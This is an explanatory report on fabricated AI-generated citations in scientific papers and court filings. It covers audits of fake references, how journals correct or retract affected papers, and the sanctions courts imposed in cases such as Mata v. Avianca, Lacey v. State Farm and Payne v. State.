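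Leftover chatbot text was very rare as a share of all papers. In March 2024 The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing, took a list of 77 suspect items from Retraction Watch and removed the book chapters, preprints and conference papers. The remaining 45 amounted to a failure rate of 0.00056%. This rate doesn't include papers whose authors deleted the chatbot's remarks before submitting.

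The best-known example, a paper on battery materials in the journal Surfaces and Interfaces, came out that same month. Its introduction began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* used the sentence to illustrate the problem. The journal retracted the paper later in 2024. Since the chatbot text opened the introduction, it is hard to believe that every reviewer and editor read the paper closely.

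According to *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* (2025), *PLOS ONE* published a paper on 4 March 2024 that contained the phrase "regenerate response" and cited 18 untraceable works, then retracted it the following month. The retracted paper's authors said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant.

Journals rarely act on these papers, and had done so for only 15 of the first 500 (3%). They retracted six, formally corrected five and silently changed five. One paper was both silently changed and formally corrected. The formal notices came a median of 104 days after publication.

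After four of the five formal corrections, the article still breached its publisher's AI policy. Two journals removed the chatbot's words or put them in brackets, but added no declaration of AI use. Annals of Medicine and Surgery left the words in place and declared the AI use only in a separate notice. The European Journal of Mass Spectrometry said it had updated the paper's acknowledgements to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but Glynn found no disclosure in the paper. Anyone who downloads one of these articles without its correction notice will not learn about the AI use.

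### Fabricated references in medical papers

Fabricated references are harder to spot than leftover text, but software can search for them in millions of papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the comparison of 26 language models, ran the largest search so far. In a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, report on about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, which the team checked in four steps:

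1. They kept the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to one particular record.
2. Software retrieved the record for each identifier, compared it with the details in the reference and flagged any mismatch.
3. Further software removed references that the first program had merely misread. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed those that looked like a real title in altered form.
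4. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classified a title that appeared in none of the four as fabricated. If the title existed but the identifier belonged to another work, they called it a reference error.

The third step separates fabrication from sloppy formatting. One paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real title is much longer and has "people with intellectual disabilities" instead of "ID". The two titles would match poorly in a simple comparison, but a person can see that the author abbreviated a real one.

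The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023. That share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate of fabricated references rose a little faster, from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 of the results without seeing the system's classifications, and the team used their findings to estimate the system's precision at 91%. If that holds throughout, roughly 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. That number could be large, because the first step excluded every fake reference without a PubMed identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) tried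 a cruder search, for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. These included a materials-science paper with at least nine fake references that the audit could not have covered.

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about the AI system behind the numbers. This is a fair criticism of the exact rates, but it weakens the evidence for the trend less. The team applied the same method to every year, and a constant error rate could not produce a tenfold rise.

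The audit can't show what caused any particular fake reference, because dishonest authors and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of papers, can also invent them. The timing points loosely to language models. The rate of fake references stayed flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that papers typically take from submission to publication, but that explains about half a year at most. Researchers presumably took the rest of the time to start using chatbots for references.

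Most of the affected papers, 91%, had only one or two fabricated references, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. These articles summarise the research on a question, and doctors often read them instead of the original studies. HealthDay reported that, according to Topaz, other papers had already cited some of the fabricated references. An author who copies a reference from a published paper has some reason to trust it, so a fake can spread without any further use of AI.

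### Other fields and conferences

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an investigation by Nature's news team that looked beyond medicine. With Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, the team randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how many serious citation errors each contained and how closely these resembled the errors in 20,000 papers that the company had generated with AI. The journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear.

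If the same proportion held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. The true figure is probably higher, because the journalists checked only the top 100, and the software had assigned some risk to a few hundred more. The sample also left out smaller publishers, which have less money for checks.

Computer science publishes much of its research at conferences instead of in journals, and papers accepted at the main conferences count as full publications. Sakai and colleagues checked all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software compared the title of each relevant reference with titles in several databases. To score the similarity of two titles, it divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the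 longer title, then subtracted the result from one. It flagged any reference whose best score was below 0.9, so a 60-character title would be flagged if at least seven characters were wrong.

The software flagged 2,950 papers. Sakai and colleagues checked them by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295; the other 90% were false alarms. The share confirmed was 5% among papers with a single flag and 77% among those with four or more. Of the 295 papers, 20 dated from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

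The detection company GPTZero found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Between three and five reviewers had read each accepted paper.

| Publications from 2025 | Share with at least one fabricated reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% | Topaz and colleagues |
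| NeurIPS papers | 1.1% | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| Works from five large publishers, all subjects | At least 1.6% | Naddaf and Quill |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers | 2.6% | Sakai and colleagues |

Some of the spread probably reflects real differences between fields, but some comes from the counting rules. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, counts as hallucinated a reference with a real title and conference but entirely wrong authors. Sakai and colleagues would also count a reference with two such major errors. Topaz and colleagues would not count the first reference, because they define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. The difference matters because language models often attach the wrong authors to a real paper.

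A faulty method can also greatly inflate the measured rate. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the share of fabricated references in survey papers on AI at 17%. Redoing the work from the papers' source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%. The original figure had come from errors in extracting and classifying the citations.

### What journals catch before publication

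Some journals now screen references when a paper arrives. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the Review of International Political Economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs plagiarism-detection software on each reference list. Real references usually match earlier bibliographies, so she manually checks any that match oddly or only in part. She bars authors from resubmitting the rejected papers.

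The organisers of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 citations in about 1,000 manuscripts for people to check. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many they rejected.

According to Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, the company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large share of them. Some publishers do, but journals also reject many weak papers for other reasons, which keeps the fake references in those papers out of print too. A rejected author can also send the same paper to a journal that doesn't check.

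In *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, Glynn proposes a stricter rule that would require authors to submit the full text of every source they cite. This would work even for books and regional journals missing from the databases, where automatic checks are weakest. But even honest authors would have to submit dozens of files for a typical paper.

### From a reader's complaint to a correction

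The first person to discover a fake reference in a published paper is often someone who wanted to read the cited work. A reader of an article in the Journal of Academic Ethics looked up several interesting sources and found that they didn't exist (Retraction Watch, 2025). In England, a colleague asked the hospital librarian Jessica Waite for two articles cited in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery. She checked the cited journal issues and found different articles there. She then searched for all 14 of the paper's references and found that 12 did not exist (Retraction Watch, 2026).

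The reader can then email the journal or post a comment on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. Comments there are public immediately, so other readers can see the problem while the journal decides what to do. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, has used PubPeer to report more than 500 papers whose DOIs were broken or led to the wrong work.

Next, the editor or publisher asks the authors to explain the references and supply the sources. In May 2026 the three editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial in their own journal. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or named the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors to verify the references. Their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, as Retraction Watch reported.

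An expression of concern could have warned readers during those six months. According to Library Learning Space, COPE advises editors not to wait for a university's investigation or for authors who won't cooperate, but it sets no deadline. An expression of concern can be followed by a correction, a retraction or no further action.

Whether publishers correct or retract a paper depends on how much damage the false references do. Publishers correct minor flaws and retract papers when the flaws invalidate the findings or point to misconduct, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document what went wrong, such as an error by a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he said, the fake references reflect broader problems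 with the content.

In early 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a paper in the International Dental Journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, which had a title similar to one of his preprints but named Nature as the journal. He reported it on PubPeer in January, and in March the journal issued a correction that cited the preprint instead. Brett Duane, a co-author, said ChatGPT had suggested the reference, the authors had added it inadvertently, and it did not affect their conclusions. He also said the team had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but they can't have verified this one.

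Replacing a single reference is reasonable when the author meant to cite a real work. Replacing the whole list is much less convincing, as with the paper Waite investigated. The author said the wrong list had been submitted and gave Retraction Watch two replacements, the first of which also contained nonexistent sources. Even if every source in the second replacement is real, readers can't tell whether the author used them to write the paper or found them afterwards to fit it.

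Journals also change papers without telling anyone. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist in the Netherlands, noticed that a journal had replaced a figure without a correction notice a month after he had seen it. He and several colleagues then searched PubPeer for comments containing terms such as "stealth" and "no erratum". They found 131 silent corrections at ten publishers, according to Physics World. Most of these may have nothing to do with AI, but any such change is hard to find because someone has to remember or save the earlier version and then complain in public.

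In February 2026, Topaz's team found no publisher action on 98.4% of the papers it had flagged for fake references. The team checked before it published its results, so many of the publishers may not have known about the problem, and the figure does not measure how publishers respond to complaints. It does show that readers should not expect a notice on an affected paper. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen their existing papers, and want indexing services to attach a warning that stays with each affected paper's record.

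### Misconduct or carelessness

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argued in a commentary on the Lancet letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They reasoned that authors accept responsibility for the entire paper and that the threat of retraction might make them check. Topaz would instead retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones, many of which he regards as honest mistakes.

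Topaz sees retraction mainly as a warning to readers that they can't rely on a paper's findings. Bauchner and Rivara also want it to deter other authors. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report supported their side by arguing that a fabricated citation proves the authors haven't read what they cite, so nothing in the paper deserves trust. An accidental error in a reference manager could explain some cases, but that becomes much less plausible as the number of fake references grows.

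A journal can retract a paper without accusing anyone of research misconduct. US federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the act departed significantly from accepted practice and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that a hallucinated citation can meet this definition. Fabrication means making up data or results, so they have to show that a citation can be data. They rely on a US government definition of research data as the recorded facts "necessary to validate research findings". Most references don't qualify, since they give credit or background and the findings would be the same without them. But in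 a review article, or in a study that measures patterns in the literature, the cited papers are the evidence. If a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a certain side effect of a drug, and those five articles don't exist, the author has made up data, much as if they had invented five patients.

Institutions then have to establish the author's state of mind. A 2024 federal rule describes recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that everyone now knows chatbots invent references, so a researcher who uses one for a review without checking its output is indifferent to a known risk. The institution would not need to prove that the researcher meant to deceive anyone.

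This second step is more doubtful. An author might say they believed a newer tool with online search was reliable, and an institution would have to decide whether that was recklessness or only poor judgment. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that institutions have found misconduct on the basis of recklessness alone in only a few cases. The first step has a weakness too, because the European definition of research data they also cite covers documents "other than scientific publications", which seems not to support counting cited papers as data.

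Resnik and Hosseini say they are not stretching a definition written long before chatbots, but applying its existing rationale to a new practice. Some might worry that universities would be overwhelmed by allegations. They respond that they aren't asking anyone to search old papers for misconduct, and that most hallucinated citations would not count as misconduct under their test, although they would still expect those citations to be corrected.

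Publishers have been more reluctant to use the word "misconduct". Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that institutions, not journals, have to determine it. Her first point is stricter than the US policy, under which recklessness is enough. She is right about institutions, because a journal can ask authors for an explanation but has little power to investigate how they worked. Sakai and colleagues also advise against penalising authors immediately, because a fake reference may come from a contaminated database.

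In 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output, such as hallucinated references. The ban does not depend on intent. After it ends, arXiv will post their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Cohen and Yagel report that some authors reacted with disbelief at being held accountable for their own reference lists.

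Hosseini is less worried about fully hallucinated citations than about inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations to real papers. People were making such errors long before chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of the quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. About half of those errors were major, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. Software that only checks whether each reference exists would not catch these errors.

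## Law firms and courts: invented citations and sanctions

Courts probably catch invented references more reliably than newsrooms or journals do, mainly because a lawsuit has two sides. A brief, a lawyer's written argument to a judge, relies on earlier court decisions. The opposing lawyers have to answer it, so they look up the decisions it cites, and their client pays for the time. They may win the argument by finding a fake case, whereas a peer reviewer gains nothing by finding a fake reference.

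A lawyer can also look up a case within seconds, because the citation gives the volume and page where the decision begins, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services in the United States, can retrieve it from that. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project for checking citations without a subscription.

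A judge can then order the lawyer to explain where the citations came from, whereas an editor can only ask, and a dishonest freelancer can stop replying. Court records therefore sometimes establish how someone wrote a text, which newsrooms and journals can rarely do.

These checks have gaps, because the opposing lawyers may be relying on AI too. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reported that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used it. Nobody knows how many fake citations courts miss, so the argument that courts do better than journals is based on how litigation works, not on a measured detection rate.

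### From the filing to the sanction

A challenge to an invented citation usually goes through these steps:

1. A lawyer signs and files a brief, making the certification that Rule 11 requires.
2. The opposing lawyers tell the court in their response that they can't find some of the cases. Sometimes the judge notices first.
3. The judge looks up the citations.
4. If the cases don't exist, the judge issues an order to show cause, which tells the lawyers to explain why the court should not punish them.
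5. The lawyers answer in writing, often in sworn statements, and may also have to appear at a hearing.
6. The judge decides on a sanction and gives the reasons in a public order.

The first high-profile case was Mata v. Avianca, decided by Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that reviewed the order, he found bad faith because of the lawyers' "conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", so their conduct after the citations were challenged counted heavily against them.

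Castel attached one of the fake cases, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his opinion as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, which lawyers would use to check the case, both imported its full text, with links to further fake cases it cited. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image. Both services now put a warning above any decision that discusses invented citations.

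Two years later, Johnson v. Dunn went through the same steps but ended with a much heavier penalty. Three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's civil rights suit, filed two motions (requests to the judge) with five case citations that ChatGPT had made up. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* recounts that the prisoner's lawyers flagged the citations in their responses. The judge, Anna Manasco, confirmed the errors herself, issued an order to show cause and held a hearing with all the lawyers involved.

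In July 2025 Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She wrote that inventing legal authority called for much more than the "reprimands and modest fines" that had become common, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that another federal judge later barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

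Since June 2023, Butler Snow's written AI policy had required lawyers to get written approval before using AI and to verify the results independently, according to the online tracker Legal AI Governance. The tracker also attributes the ChatGPT research to one partner. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason why a fine and a reprimand would not be enough for the three lawyers.

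### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms on Wall Street, also had a policy. It required lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had done so. In its office manual, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had general rules for reviewing citations in its filings.

On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan concerning Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and linked to a Cambodian conglomerate that ran forced-labour scams. The company's liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to compensate victims. They needed the court to recognise the foreign insolvency proceeding under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that allows American courts to assist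 in such cases.

Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, discovered the errors. According to Legal Cheek, it told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April, a week after the filing. The next day he phoned Boies Schiller to thank the firm and apologise, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and on Saturday he wrote to the chief bankruptcy judge, Martin Glenn.

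In Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), Joe Patrice goes through the firm's letter about errors in a motion. Dietderich, who wrote the letter, admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations and apologised on behalf of the whole team. He said the lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The citation review then missed the AI's errors, along with others that seemed to come at least partly from human mistakes.

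A schedule attached to the letter listed about 40 corrections, by Patrice's count, to the motion, the petition, two procedural motions and a couple of declarations. Some fixed wrong volume or page numbers, while others removed quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Not all the errors came from AI. One declaration, for instance, needed its citations to human rights reports reformatted.

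The firm also reviewed its other filings in the matter and found only minor or clerical errors that it didn't attribute to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Hoodline's *Wall Street Law Giant Eats Crow In Manhattan Court* (2026) reported that the firm had filed a corrected motion by 22 April. The press does not seem to have reported any later ruling by Glenn on the errors.

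This was a fuller correction than most newspapers or journals make. The firm listed each error, said which safeguards had failed and checked its related work. Even so, Patrice could not tell how automated the firm's drafting was, and the letter does not show how much of the motion AI wrote. He estimated that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks.

The firm's AI policy and citation review both depended on its own lawyers doing tedious checks under the pressure of an emergency filing. Boies Schiller had a stronger incentive to check the filing because every error it found weakened the motion it was opposing.

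### A brief that passed between two firms

In Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance dispute, two law firms failed to catch invented citations. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case, to decide which of State Farm's documents its lawyers could keep confidential. His sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), traces the errors from one firm to the other.

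Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used AI tools to produce an outline for the plaintiff's brief. He sent it to K&L Gates, a much larger firm that shared the case, without telling the lawyers there that he had used AI. They put his research in the brief and didn't ask how he had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

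The newspapers that printed a reading list of nonexistent books had trusted their supplier in much the same way. K&L Gates had even less excuse, because its lawyers were putting the research into a brief for a judge.

State Farm's lawyers had no chance to point out the errors before Wilner read the brief, because the two sides filed at the same time. He found them himself. The brief quoted a long passage that strongly supported the plaintiff, so he went to Westlaw to read the cited decision, which was real but didn't contain the passage.

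Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities that he could not confirm. K&L Gates removed them and sent a revised brief later that day, and an associate thanked him for catching errors that the lawyers had "inadvertently included". The revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Nobody mentioned AI until Wilner issued an order to show cause. The lawyers then admitted what they had done in sworn statements and handed over the AI-generated outline.

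Wilner found their conduct tantamount to bad faith and thought the second submission was perhaps the worst part. He struck the plaintiff's briefs and denied her access to the documents she had requested, although she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for the cost of his own work on the problem and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal fees, a total of $31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he considered their admissions full and sincere.

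The lawyers had pointed out in their defence that the AI's account of the law was roughly right. Wilner had noticed this too, but did not accept it as an excuse. He wrote that the fake authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in his order.

### Prosecutors and judges

In Georgia, fake cases ended up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI to draft the state's briefs against the request and a proposed order for the judge to issue. The judge denied the request in September 2025 in an order that was largely Leslie's work. Nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

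When Georgia Supreme Court justices asked about these citations in March 2026, Leslie said she did not believe her version of the order had contained them. Two days later the court ordered a written explanation. She then admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI and that nobody had independently verified the citations. She identified 12 more faulty citations in her filings to the trial court and withdrew nine from her brief to the Supreme Court.

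In *Payne v. State* (2026), a decision written by Justice Land, the court suspended Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training. The court also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. Payne was therefore still waiting for a valid answer to her request more than seven months after the first order.

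The majority admonished the district attorney's office because Leslie had filed the briefs on its behalf. Two justices dissented on this point because the district attorney, Tasha Mosley, had apologised, promised new procedures and already disciplined Leslie. Mosley had suspended Leslie and filed a grievance with the State Bar, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026). The court did not sanction the trial judge, but urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because AI may have helped to write them.

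A senior crown prosecutor in England also cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

Two US federal judges issued faulty orders in 2025 that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law, attributed fake quotations to defendants and referred to people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled* reported that in both cases the parties pointed out the errors and the judge withdrew the order.

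Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued his order on 20 July and replaced it three days later. He removed the original from public view so that nobody would cite it by mistake. The court's docket, the public list of filings and orders in a case, recorded the replacement, so the correction was not quite silent. But he did not publicly explain AI's part in the original order until October, when Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about it. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review.

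In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT. According to FedScoop, Neals said the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the policies of both his chambers and the intern's law school. He has since adopted a written policy that bars clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. Wingate instead requires that a second clerk review every draft and that staff attach a printout of each cited case.

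The usual procedure works less well when the judge is the author. The parties can ask a judge to correct an order, as they did here, but they can't issue an order to show cause. Wingate didn't explain the mistakes until a senator asked him to. Before that, in an August order, he had described them as "clerical". He later said he had meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in his legal reasoning.

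### Who gets caught

Most counts of these cases come from one database. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). On 23 November 2026 the database listed 2,334 cases worldwide, up from 2,184 on 10 October.

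Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though some of the included decisions involve alleged AI use that nobody confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. It also leaves out fake citations that no court discussed in writing.

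The warnings on Westlaw and Lexis offer a rough check on his coverage. UNC Law Library found 797 decisions with such a warning on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis in early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. His longer list suggests that he isn't missing many decisions that the commercial services have flagged.

People representing themselves account for most of the US cases. When Vaquill counted the entries on 12 October, 885 of the 1,492 (59%) involved a self-represented party and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. The rest mostly concerned experts, judges and prosecutors. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK collection, which includes suspected and disputed cases. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classified 64% of the first 100 entries as involving self-represented parties and 18% as involving lawyers, with the others mixed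 or unclear.

Lee points out that the shares he reports don't show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many documents each group files with AI's help.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined the 114 US cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers or paralegals up to October 2025. She read the court orders to identify who was responsible, then looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices.

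| Size of firm or office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Lawyers for the plaintiff were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the orders identified the AI tool, and 18 of those named some version of ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized four times within 30 days.

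Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a lawyer in a solo or small practice who represents a plaintiff and uses ChatGPT. She attributes this partly to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which is plausible. Solo and small practices account for 90% of the cases, but she also describes them as dominating the profession, so that figure alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. To show that, one would need to compare their share of the cases with their share of all court filings.

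Large firms may also be better at keeping their mistakes out of the data. The database records decisions, so a firm that admits its mistakes by letter, as Sullivan & Cromwell did, might never appear in it if the judge writes nothing about them.

Paying for a specialist tool does not reliably prevent hallucinations. Pfefferkorn found six cases involving Westlaw's AI tools and three involving Lexis's. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems, which look up real documents before they answer.

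### What sanctions courts impose

Judges have wide discretion over sanctions. At the lenient end, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). But a lawyer's fake citations can also lose the client's case. Judge Katherine Polk Failla of New York entered a default judgment against a company in a trademark suit after its lawyer, Steven Feldman, submitted false citations on three occasions. She wrote that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that he later had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use.

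Between these extremes, courts have imposed a wide variety of penalties:

| Sanction | Case | Amount or length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fletcher v. Experian (US, 2026) | $2,500 | Vaquill |
| Fine and the opponent's costs | Lewis v. Eagle County (Colorado, 2025) | $3,000 and $25,000 | Charlotin |
| Largest payment in a US case involving a lawyer | Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204 | Vaquill |
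| Loss of an expert's fee | A regional court in Darmstadt (Germany, 2025) | The whole fee | Charlotin |
| Notice to other judges | LaRoche v. Sterett (Vermont, 2025) | Lawyer had to file the order in all pending Vermont Superior Court cases | Charlotin |
| Fine and suspension from one court | Lnu v. Blanche (US, 2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months | Vaquill |
| Suspension from legal practice | People v. Crabill (Colorado, 2023) | A year and a day, of which he served 90 days | Vaquill |

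The large sums are unusual. When Vaquill counted the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment was $3,000. These payments include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. Charlotin had marked 116 of the 587 entries (20%) as leading to a professional sanction.

People who represent themselves generally receive lighter penalties. In the database's entries for early November 2025, most received a warning or no penalty. In one exception, the court struck a Washington state couple's filing and made them pay $100.

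The sanction depends heavily on how a lawyer responds when challenged. In Fletcher, the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The judges in Lnu said much the same about two lawyers who corrected their brief without disclosing the AI use. In Couvrette, somebody deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, and the court called this a cover-up. Crabill found the problem before his hearing, didn't tell the judge and falsely blamed an intern.

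A lawyer who discovers a fake citation therefore has good reason to report it at once. If the opponent is about to find it anyway, admitting the mistake usually does the lawyer less harm. A writer who admits to using AI, by contrast, can lose a commission whether or not the article contains an error, as several newspaper contributors did.

### Why accurate AI-written briefs stay invisible

In practice, as under Rule 11, courts punish false citations and dishonesty about them, but seldom undisclosed AI use by itself. Justice Land wrote in Payne that the court had "no rule against the responsible use of artificial intelligence software by attorneys". Leslie would also have broken the court's rules if she had invented the cases herself.

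Wilner came closest to treating non-disclosure as wrong in itself. He called the undisclosed use of AI for the first draft in Lacey "flat-out wrong" and listed it among his reasons for the sanction. But he was mostly concerned that Copeland had put his colleagues at risk by not telling them the research came from AI, and that K&L Gates had hidden the cause of the errors from him. If all 27 citations had been correct, he would have had no reason to ask how the lawyers wrote the brief.

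Some courts require lawyers to declare AI use, but the usual procedure starts when somebody can't find a citation. This can miss a brief that cites a real case but exaggerates what the judge decided. The opponent may just argue that the brief misreads the case, as lawyers did long before AI. According to UNC Law Library, courts recognise fake cases and fake quotations more easily than such misstatements.

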